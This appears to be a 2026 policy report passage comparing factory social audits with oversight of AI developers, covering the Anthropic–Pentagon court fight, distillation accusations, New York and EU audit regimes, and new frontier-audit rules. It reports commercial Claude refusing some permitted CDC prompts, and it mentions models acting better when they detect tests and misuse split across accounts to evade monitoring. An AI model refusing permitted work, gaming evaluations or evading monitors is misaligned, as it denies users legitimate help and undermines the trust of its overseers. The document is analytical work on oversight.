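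The Department defended the designation in a four-page memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael. He wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation, and that the company had become hostile in the press. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes press reports in the court record which said that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir, a defence contractor, about the role of Anthropic's technology in the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei had told the Department before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use.

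This last complaint matters for any developer that can't read a customer's prompts. Anthropic could learn how the military used Claude only if someone told it, and when one of its executives asked a contractor, the Department treated the question as evidence that the company was a risk.

### Two courts and two laws

The Department had relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

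In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August 2026. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it and had denied the company a fair chance to respond. The law behind the designation covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a military system. By the time she ruled, the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic had secret access to Claude on military systems. Lin also found it hard to reconcile the designation with the government's other behaviour. On 4 March, for instance, Michael had written to Amodei about the contract, "I think we are very close here." She accepted that the Department was free to choose another supplier.

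On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the separate designation by two votes to one, applying a 2018 law with a wider definition of supply-chain risk. CCIA, a technology trade association, had backed Anthropic in court. Its *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority read "manipulate" to cover any skilful control of a product, even without a bad motive. The majority accepted that Anthropic had noble intentions but considered them irrelevant. Anthropic objected that it could not alter a model once the military had installed it. The judges replied that Anthropic shaped each new version through training, and that the Department could not use the same version indefinitely.

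The majority also rejected the free-speech claim, finding that the Department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term and not for its views on AI regulation. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, the majority found too that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government users asked for. One such episode appears milder in the California record. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix this.

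Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought that Congress had aimed the law at people who sabotage products by deception, and that it did not cover a contractor that openly enforced restrictions the government disliked.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* (2026) predicted from the court's past behaviour that it would probably agree. The designation that the ruling upheld stays in force in the meantime. The Pentagon had moved 90 per cent of its classified AI work off Anthropic by September, according to Constantin's *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning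 from an Anthropic researcher* (2026). The rest was due to follow by October, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026).

### Does the dispute refute the prediction of leniency?

The dispute counts against the prediction that developers go easy on valuable customers. Anthropic risked an agreement worth up to US$200 million. It later gave the appeals court evidence of possible cancellations worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. No scandal or lawsuit had forced it to hold out, and a company that weighed only immediate profit would probably have signed.

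However, the dispute tested Anthropic's willingness to keep a rule rather than to punish a violation. Nobody showed that the Department had broken either of the two rules, and Anthropic had no way to find out. Anthropic was also flexible about almost everything else. It had given the Department a looser policy from the start and offered to loosen it further, and a small customer could hardly have negotiated such terms. The prediction may therefore hold for most rules but fail for the few a developer cares about most.

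The refusal also does not prove that Anthropic put principle before long-term profit, because other customers may trust it more for refusing, and some of its staff might have left if it had given in.

The case also shows a limit of the factory comparison, since a brand that drops a supplier rarely has to fear retaliation. President Trump ordered every federal agency to drop Anthropic, and Hegseth tried to turn its commercial partners against it. Henderson warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

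A later presidential memorandum goes further, telling agencies to ensure that no company can, without prior approval, disable, degrade or modify an AI system the military depends on, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*. If agencies do this, a developer that discovered the military violating its usage policy could not suspend the service on its own authority.

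The government has a serious argument. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank that supported the government in the appeals court, objects to a supplier holding a "private veto" over lawful operations. Voters have no say over who runs Anthropic, whereas they can remove a president. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the government's lawyer told the appeals court there was a "very real prospect of new red lines". An army has good reason to worry about a supplier that may add conditions later. But Anthropic's lawyer answered, and Lin agreed, that a department that doesn't trust a supplier can buy from someone else without declaring that supplier a threat.

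### What other developers agreed to

OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon hours after the government punished Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026). In a leaked message to his staff, Amodei dismissed the deal's reported "safety layer" as "safety theater". He was criticising a rival on the day he lost a customer to it, so his opinion isn't strong evidence about how well those safeguards work.

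In May 2026 the Department announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their models on its classified networks. The White House fact sheet does not name the companies or give their terms. Under Hegseth's January order, all the contracts should allow any lawful use. He had told Amodei that the Department had many other suppliers who had never raised Anthropic's concerns.

Outsiders have little chance of checking what limits remain. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) drew on records of the military's dealings with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI that The Intercept had to sue to obtain. Even with a strict clause in such a contract, a developer might have the same problem Anthropic had, because it can't tell whether a customer is complying if it can't see the customer's prompts.

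If the Department wants a model for either of the two uses that Anthropic refused, it can now ask several other companies, though none of this shows that it has. One developer's refusal can't prevent a use that its competitors will permit, just as a strict brand can't improve conditions at a factory that has plenty of other buyers.

### Hidden customers and distillation

Some customers conceal who they are. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict customers from using it to build competing models.

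Anthropic had made a similar accusation in February against the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. It counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and said that services reselling access to Claude were involved. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, so a Chinese developer that wanted access had to use an intermediary or a false identity.

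In talks with the United States in July, Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique, Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). That is a fair answer to the suggestion that distillation is wrong in itself, but it doesn't address the accusation that customers hid their identities. The accusers rely largely on records that outsiders can't examine, and no court has tested their evidence. One US official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

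These accusations fit the prediction that people who lose access will look for a less visible route. They don't show how many people gave up instead, so they can't show how much misuse the restrictions prevented.

A developer selling through a reseller is in much the same position as a brand whose supplier subcontracts without authorisation. Each deals with an intermediary and doesn't know whom the intermediary deals with in turn. The supplier can pass an audit without the brand learning anything about the unapproved workshop, just as the developer can verify a reseller's identity without learning anything about its customers.

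When a factory subcontracts an order, the work leaves the approved site and the brand's auditor has nothing to inspect, whereas a reseller's requests still pass through the developer's servers. The developer can read every request and look for patterns across accounts, which is how Anthropic could count the exchanges. But it doesn't know the sender's name and can't see what the sender does with the answers. A request for help with a mathematical proof looks much the same whether it comes from a student or from a company collecting training data. A downloaded model is more like the unknown workshop, because its requests never reach the developer.

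The comparison also fails because the two practices harm different parties. Unauthorised subcontracting mostly harms the people in the workshop, while the brand may even benefit from a lower price. Distillation harms the developer itself by helping a competitor catch up. Developers therefore have a strong commercial reason to look for distillers, and their success at finding them is weak evidence of how hard they would look for a scammer who used the same reseller to defraud strangers.

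## What audits of AI systems and companies have shown so far

Outsiders have begun to audit AI too, and New York City was the first place to require audits of commercial AI software. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has applied to employers that use certain automated tools to choose among job applicants or staff seeking promotion. Each must hire and pay an independent auditor every year, publish a summary of the results on its website, and tell applicants it uses the tool.

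Most employers lease these tools from a vendor. The city has no power over vendors based elsewhere, so the law puts every duty on the employer. The law is therefore an imperfect guide to audits of AI developers, but it has been in force long enough for researchers to study who complied and what the auditors could find out.

### What a bias audit measures

The auditor works out how often the tool selects people of each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. The auditor then divides each group's rate by the rate of the most-selected group. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, give the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women:

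impact ratio for women = 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.8

American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb, and Local Law 144 sets no minimum of its own. An employer whose tool scored 0.3 could publish the figure and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though a rejected applicant might use the figure in a lawsuit. The audit doesn't have to cover age or disability. An employer that breaks the law risks a fine of US$500 to US$1,500 per violation per day.

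### Employers who ruled themselves out

The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. Under the city's rules, a tool meets this standard if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a human conclusion. Two employers can therefore use identical software and reach opposite answers about whether they need an audit, depending on how each describes its hiring process.

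Groves and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, interviewed 16 auditors and other experts and read the public comments on the draft rules. They found that vendors had lobbied for narrower definitions. Civil society groups wanted the city to delete the words "substantially assist" because employers could use them to escape the law, but the words stayed. Some of the researchers had submitted comments on the civil society side, but auditors who earn their living from the law also told them that its scope was too open to interpretation.

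For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search for employers' audits and notices in autumn 2023, as a job applicant might, spending up to half an hour on each employer. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 a notice. Among the 267 with jobs open in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

The 95 per cent of employers for which the students found no audit may not all have broken the law. An employer might use no such tool, have decided that its tool was exempt, or have hidden the report where the students couldn't find it. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider can count the employers that comply but not the ones that don't. Of the 26 employers that replied to a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New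 York. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) also found employers avoiding the tools, even though the city had not yet taken action against anyone.

A brand has a list of its direct suppliers, so it can see which ones have no audit report. New York had no such list and no central register of audits. Two months after the law took effect, Fleischer-Black's *NYC AI Audit Law* reported results from five companies, found through tips and searches. A month earlier, Wright's team had found audits from 14 employers.

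### What the published audits left out

Wright and colleagues found that only nine of 386 impact ratios in early audits were below 0.8, the threshold set by the four-fifths rule. But auditors told Groves and colleagues that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail that rule, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then decided not to publish it. One employer took down a report that contained ratios below 0.8. Its reason is not publicly known, and it may have just stopped using the tool.

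An employer has a financial reason to withhold a bad audit result. The maximum fine for a single continuing violation is about US$547,500 a year, while a discrimination case built on the employer's own published figures could cost far more. As a result, the public will see mostly favourable audits even if the auditors are honest.

Gerchick and colleagues later collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, 116 in all, and their results were less favourable. In 53 per cent of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier figure because an audit contains many ratios, and one low ratio is enough for it to be counted. It also shows that auditors hired by employers or vendors did include unfavourable numbers in published reports. The law prescribes the calculation, so auditors have little room to present a bad ratio favourably.

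There is much more room in the choice of data. In 83 per cent of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and the auditor left those people out of the calculation. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter by assuming that all the missing applicants belonged to one group. If *s* people from that group were selected out of *n* known applicants, and *x* applicants are missing, the group's true selection rate lies between

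s ÷ (n + x) and (s + x) ÷ (n + x)

If 25 women were missing from the example above, the women's selection rate could be anywhere from 32 per cent (40 ÷ 125) to 52 per cent (65 ÷ 125). With the men's rate still at 50 per cent, the impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.64 to 1.04, so readers can learn very little from the published 0.8.

On this assumption, which the researchers acknowledge is extreme, 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants were distributed like the known ones, the share fell to 28 per cent.

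Some audits had almost no connection with real hiring. The law allows auditors to use test data when an employer has too little of its own, and 16 per cent of the reports used it. In some of these, the auditor made up applicants' scores with a random number generator. An employer can also rely on data pooled from other companies that use the same tool, even if those companies set a different passing score. Readers often couldn't tell whether any of the data came from the employer that posted the audit.

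The auditors' accounts help explain this. They often had to persuade a vendor to provide data when the law did not require it to cooperate. One client had no records of applicants' sex and assumed an even split because the national population is about half female. One auditor said he would never cheat, but that "we could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results."

Auditors also disagreed about what independence required. Some employers had another department do the audit and called it independent. Some auditors sold advice along with the audit, while others thought an auditor should never advise. Those who sold advice had a practical argument, because a client with better records is easier to audit properly. The danger is that the auditor comes to earn more from the advice than from the audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that before the energy company Enron collapsed, it paid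 its auditor, Arthur Andersen, US$27 million for consulting and US$25 million for auditing.

Auditors said that the law had made clients think about bias for the first time, and that some clients became more willing to share data once the first results pointed to a problem. But Gerchick and colleagues could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, although the law requires a new audit every year while the employer uses the tool.

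### When the Comptroller checked the city

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the city's AI hiring law, Local Law 144, mainly in response to complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review that called the department's first two years of enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75 per cent of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. According to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, one caller was told to complain to the employer.

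The department had also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations, involving audit quality, auditor independence, the data and how companies had posted the results. This resembles the back-checks in Gujarat, except that the second reviewer was checking the regulator. The Comptroller called the violations potential, and a full investigation might not confirm them all. But the department had not used its own workbook for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office, so its lower count is hard to trust.

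All 32 companies had published something, so the review could find faults in the audits of employers that had tried to comply, but it could not identify employers that had wrongly decided they were exempt.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. The low number of complaints is weak evidence of compliance, because a rejected applicant can rarely tell whether software made the decision or how much weight the employer gave it. The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but it refused to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them. Timko and Schmidt have an interest in stricter enforcement because they work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and had produced a fifth of the reports in Gerchick's sample.

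The city may now be stepping up enforcement. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a department with more money and staff under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who came from the Federal Trade Commission. The law firm expects more aggressive enforcement and advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use.

### Bad marks for large platforms

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires yearly independent audits of the online platforms and search engines that the European Commission designates as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Auditors examine how each service meets its duties under the Act, such as assessing the risks it creates.

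The platform still chooses and pays the auditor. But in the year before the audit, the auditor must not have sold the platform other services related to the matters being audited, and the fee must not depend on the result. The auditor must give an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative".

In the first round of reports, published in late 2024, auditors gave negative opinions to several of the largest platforms. This is good evidence that auditors don't always give clean reports to the companies that pay them. However, one failed obligation is enough to make the overall opinion negative, so a negative opinion can reflect anything from a minor lapse to a serious failure. The opinions also don't show whether an auditor chosen by the Commission would have been harsher.

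The rules around the audit probably help. The Commission reads the reports and can fine a platform up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover, so its own investigation could embarrass an auditor who missed an obvious breach. A platform that gets anything less than a positive opinion has a month to explain how it will follow the auditor's recommendations or why it won't, whereas New York doesn't require an employer with a bad impact ratio to explain anything.

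### Outside tests of frontier models

Assessments of frontier developers are mostly voluntary and much less uniform. *Frontier AI Auditing*, the fullest account of them, describes practice at the end of 2025. Its many authors include staff of METR and Apollo Research, which test frontier models, and staff of other organisations that would gain work if audits became more common. They have an interest in presenting current practice as inadequate, but they also know the terms on which developers give testers access.

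Most outside testers get the same access as any customer. They send the model requests and study the answers. A few get a version of the model before its release, rarely more than a few weeks ahead, and they often have only days to test it. Some have also seen internal documents, samples of the model's written reasoning, or a version with fewer safeguards, which makes it easier to find out what the model could do if someone got past the safeguards. Testers rarely see the training data or the model's internal workings.

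| Outside assessment | What the assessors had | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute and US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tests before release | Deeper access than most private testers | Developers fixed safety problems before release |
| METR, review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | The company's methods, test results, and information about deployment and safeguards | An outside opinion on the company's own risk assessment |
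| METR, analysis of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex-Max | Private statements from OpenAI about its plans and the progress it expected | A risk analysis that looked ahead to later models |
| Several outside reviewers, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss | Earlier drafts of the risk assessment | Criticisms and recommendations |

The government tests are the clearest case of outside findings changing what a developer released. The institutes could not fine anyone, so the fixes are evidence against the prediction that findings without consequences change little. But a developer may well want to fix a weakness in its safeguards once it learns of it. A harder test would be whether a developer would cancel a profitable model because of such a finding.

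METR's review of the sabotage report is closer to an ordinary audit. Anthropic had assessed the risk that its models would undermine the people relying on them, and METR examined the reasoning and evidence behind that assessment. METR has also read the unredacted version of a developer's safety document and said publicly whether the redactions were reasonable. This is useful because the public can't do it themselves, and a factory's customers might have wanted a similar check when Intertek produced two reports on V.K. Garment. But METR relied largely on what Anthropic gave it, much as a social auditor relies on the payroll records that a manager hands over.

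Apollo Research focuses on whether models deceive people. Models can sometimes detect that they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test may not carry over to ordinary use. A factory manager has to arrange good behaviour for the auditors, but a model could behave better during a test without anyone at the company intending it.

Technical problems can also interfere with testing. Developers limit how many requests a tester may send, or update the model partway through, which can invalidate earlier results. An overloaded service may switch to a weaker version without telling anyone. Developers often decline to rule out training on the tester's questions, and a model trained on them could score better on the next test without being any safer.

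### Who pays and who may publish

Charities and the developers themselves pay for most of this work. Each assessment usually has its own confidential contract, which sets what the testers can examine and publish. Some developers name their outside testers in the documents that accompany a new model, while Google DeepMind often mentions outside testing without saying who did it. If a company doesn't name its testers, readers can't ask them whether they agree with its summary of their findings.

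Even testers who take no money from developers depend on them for access to the next model. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that testers may soften their conclusions to keep that access, because developers take part voluntarily and can stop. Factory auditors face much the same incentive. The incentive isn't evidence that METR or Apollo has softened any conclusions.

There are also few outside testers. METR had between 21 and 50 staff and Apollo about 15 to 20, while the UK institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. With that funding, the institute doesn't need fees from developers, but it still needs them to give it access. OpenAI and Anthropic have continuing arrangements with outside testers. Meta, Mistral and xAI have been less consistent, and there was no known outside testing of Chinese models before release.

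### Few outsiders test how usage policies are enforced

Nearly all of this work examines the model. Outsiders have paid much less attention to how well a developer spots and stops customers who misuse it, and one paper reported no known outside assessment of a developer's safety culture. A tester may find that a model refuses to help with a cyberattack, but a criminal can split the attack into harmless-looking requests and send them from several accounts. Researchers have shown that this works, and investigators have since found real cases. Only a test of the developer's monitoring across accounts would show whether the developer can detect such an attack.

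Testers have to run such a test from ordinary accounts, without privileged access, because the developer may treat accounts differently if it knows they belong to testers. They also have to break the usage policy on purpose. Unlike social auditors, who enter a factory with permission, they could be banned or sued for their work, so they need a promise of protection from the developer, or protection under the law, before they start.

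## New rules for auditing frontier developers, compared with the factory record

Until now, outsiders have examined frontier developers mostly because the developers agreed to it. In 2026 Illinois passed a law that makes the largest developers hire an auditor every year, California began to regulate the auditors, and six companies promised the White House that they would bring in an auditor. The first Illinois audits are more than a year away, so nobody can yet measure what the law achieves. But we can check the text of the new rules and promises for the weaknesses that let bad factories pass their audits.

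### Illinois checks a plan that the developer wrote

Illinois enacted the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) in July 2026. California and New York had already passed laws that make large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Only Illinois added a yearly independent audit, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

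The audit duty begins on 1 January 2028. It applies to a company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, if the company and its affiliates took in over US$500 million in the previous calendar year. The law would not cover a company that built an equally dangerous model with less computing.

New York's hiring law let employers decide quietly that it did not apply to them. Illinois will make this harder. From January 2027, it will require every large frontier developer to file a yearly statement, and it will publish a list of those that have filed. Few companies train models on this scale, so a missing name should be easy to spot.

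Each developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe and what it will do about the danger. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over US$1 billion in damage. The model must also contribute by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

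The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its duties regarding the framework, the reports it publishes with each new model, and honesty about its safety work. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls and explain any serious departures from the rules.

A brand writes the code that its suppliers must follow, but in Illinois a developer writes its own framework. Suppose a framework promises extra safeguards once a model can give a novice real help in making a pathogen, and the company's own test finds that the model can't. The auditor can confirm that staff ran the test and that the right executive approved the decision. But the company may have complied with its framework even if the test was too weak to detect that ability. Similarly, an auditor at Rana Plaza could complete the checklist even though the building was about to collapse.

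Publishing the framework does let outsiders criticise a weak test. A developer that materially changes its framework must also publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

The audit will cover little of how developers enforce their usage policies. A developer must publish the general restrictions on each new model's use. If its framework relies on account monitoring to stop people from getting help with a weapon, the auditor has a reason to check that the monitoring works. But the law doesn't require the auditor to check whether the developer catches romance scams, or whether it suspends large customers as readily as small ones.

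### What the auditor may see, and who renews the contract

Illinois has adopted the auditee-pays model, in which the developer chooses and pays its auditor, but with some limits. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the audit's result.

The new rules don't deal with the pressure that factory auditors described most often, the fear of losing the next job. A developer can legally pay an auditor a fixed fee, receive a harsh report and hire someone else the following year. Illinois also doesn't limit how many years a developer may keep the same auditor. It doesn't define "financial interest" either, so an audit firm might be able to sell the developer advice as well, as Arthur Andersen did to Enron.

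The rules give auditors much stronger access rights than any social auditor has. The developer must provide all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including full versions of documents it has published with parts blacked out. However, it may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. Developers have good reason to do this, because a leaked description of a security flaw could help an attacker. But an auditor without notes will struggle to compare documents read on different days, and a second auditor will have little to check the first one's work against.

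Illinois doesn't require back-checks and has no rule on advance notice of audits. Since the developer books the auditor, it will know when the audit is coming. A company that had skipped its safety reviews could write false minutes for them in the weeks before the audit, much as factories prepare false payrolls. Dated electronic records make this riskier if the auditor gets to see them.

The law also contains nothing specific about interviewing staff. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that auditors "need access to people, primarily." He said that giving an auditor a million documents has the same effect as giving them nothing.

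### The state gets the redacted copy

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as it safely can.

The developer sends the same redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. Even if these officials ask for the report, the law entitles them only to a redacted version. The developer keeps the full report for as long as it offers a frontier model, plus five years.

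In Illinois, the developer can write the summary of its own audit. This could repeat what happened at V.K. Garment and Brightway, where the reports or summaries that outsiders relied on left out the worst findings.

The law provides some protection. A developer can face a penalty for a materially misleading statement about how well it follows its framework, unless it made the statement reasonably and in good faith. The lead auditor must sign the report, which must describe the methods and the kinds of information examined, so readers can see what the auditor did not examine.

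Outsiders can't tell whether a redaction hides a trade secret or an embarrassing failure. Illinois could let the Attorney General's staff read the full report at the developer's office, under the same restrictions as the auditor. This would be a safeguard like METR's review of one developer's redactions.

### A fine of less than a day's revenue

Only the Attorney General can enforce the law. The maximum penalty is US$1 million for a first violation and US$3 million for each later one. Developers can face penalties for skipping the audit, failing to publish a required document, making false safety statements, failing to report a serious incident or breaking their own frameworks.

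For the smallest company covered, US$1 million is less than one day's revenue. A developer that cares only about money won't give up US$20 million from an early release to avoid a US$1 million fine, even if the fine is certain. Customers and investors might put more pressure on the developer than the fine does, but only if the problem appears in the published version of the report.

The law sets no deadline for making the improvements the auditor recommends, whereas a SMETA audit gives a factory a date for each repair. A developer would still take a risk by ignoring a finding that it had broken its framework, because the state could use the audit as evidence. Cooley, a law firm that advises technology companies, warns that audit reports "may inadvertently become roadmaps for regulators".

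The firm suggests that developers review the role of legal privilege, which keeps some communications with lawyers confidential. Companies need to be able to get legal advice in private. But if a developer had its lawyers rehearse the audit, it could learn about the worst problems early and decide which to fix and which to withhold from the real auditor.

The law sets no penalty for an auditor who signs a false report. Gujarat's regulator could at least disqualify auditors for that.

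### Employees who know where to look

An auditor may need a tip from someone who knows which document to ask for. Illinois bars frontier developers from silencing or retaliating against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the Act. These employees can report to the state, a federal authority or a manager, and can use the Attorney General's hotline. Large developers must also set up an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report.

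This is far more than most garment workers have, but it has gaps. The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, so other staff have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. The list of people an employee can safely report to doesn't include the outside auditor. An engineer who contradicts the company's documents in an audit interview may therefore have less protection than one who phones the Attorney General. The Act also doesn't list retaliation among the violations it punishes with fines.

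At V.K. Garment, managers went looking for the workers who had told auditors the truth. Illinois could reduce that danger by adding auditors to the list.

### California registers the auditors

California's governor signed two laws on 9 September 2026, according to Fox-Sowell (2026), *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*. SB 813 requires a state agency to bring together working groups that will set standards for "independent verification organisations", which check whether AI systems comply with state law. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors, sets rules on their independence and integrity, and bars anyone unregistered from offering or conducting an AI audit.

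Neither law requires a developer to have an audit, as *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes them. The Transparency Coalition, the advocacy group that published it, advised lawmakers on these bills. The group also reports that Virginia has asked a commission to recommend how the state should license auditors.

A register addresses the problem of deciding which auditors are competent, which Illinois leaves mostly to the developer. It could also let a regulator stop a dishonest auditor from working. But factories could still look for a lenient firm on Sedex's approved list, and developers could do the same in California unless the new standards prevent it.

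### Six companies and a voluntary promise

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI business, which early reports called xAI and later ones SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of checks in the two-page text:

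- controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, in training and after release
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and problems get fixed
- an outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes what they find

Brands often ignored the factory audit reports they received. The board committee addresses this failure because, under the accord, the auditor's findings should reach directors who have a duty to follow them up.

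The accord creates no legal duties. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. It originally had no deadlines either, but the White House announced some on 3 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Each company has promised to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for its technical controls in place by 31 January 2027. There is no deadline for finishing an audit.

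The auditors will therefore arrive a month before the standards do. A company might reasonably ask its new auditor to help write them, and the auditor would then be assessing its own advice. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticises the accord because it doesn't define independence, specify who is qualified to carry out an assessment or explain how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality.

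Desai's company sells AI assessments and would benefit from rules that favour accredited firms. The criticism is still fair, because factory auditors with narrow instructions produced clean reports on dangerous buildings. Another auditor, in *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), wants rules to stop careless competitors from undercutting careful ones.

A federal rule could eventually replace the one in Illinois, because the state will let a developer comply with a federal law or guidance document instead if it requires equivalent incident reports and audits. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June 2026, includes a subtitle on independent verification and whistleblower protection. The voluntary accord could hardly qualify as a substitute, because it doesn't require anything.

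### Europe asks outsiders to test the model

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". The law presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. A code of practice published in July 2025 describes one way to meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign when the code came out.

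Under the code's chapter on safety and security, a signatory must test its model for each systemic risk and also have qualified independent evaluators do so. Auditors under the Illinois rules mainly check whether a company followed its plan, while the European evaluators examine what the model can do and could therefore discover that the company's own test was too easy.

The code lets a developer skip the outside tests in two cases: if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if the developer searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. In the second case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception is a sensible response to a shortage of experts, but a developer might also find no evaluators because it offered them too little time or money.

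The developer still chooses the evaluators and knows when they will test. The table compares the four sets of rules on the points that mattered in factories.

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | White House accord | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses and pays | The developer | No duty to have an audit | The developer | The developer |
| Notice | No rule | Standards still to come | No known rule | No surprise tests required |
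| Scope | The developer's framework, model reports and safety statements | Compliance with state law | Whether internal controls work | What the model can do, for each systemic risk |
| Access | All necessary materials, with limits on notes and copies | Standards still to come | Undefined | Adequate access to the model and information about it |
| Back-checks | None | None known | None known | None required, but the EU's AI Office can test models itself |
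| Publication | A summary and a redacted report | Standards still to come | No known duty | A summary, where needed to deal with the risk |
| Sanction | Up to US$1 million, then US$3 million | A ban on unregistered auditors | None | Under the AI Act, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Protected complaints | Staff who manage serious risks | Covered by an earlier state law | None known | EU whistleblower law, and a promise not to retaliate |

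None of the rules requires a surprise visit or a second auditor. In all three that provide for outside checks, the developer chooses who does them.

### How much the auditor takes on trust

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes four "AI assurance levels" so that readers can tell a quick test from a thorough investigation. At higher levels, the auditor has more access, spends longer on the work and has to rely less on the company's word.

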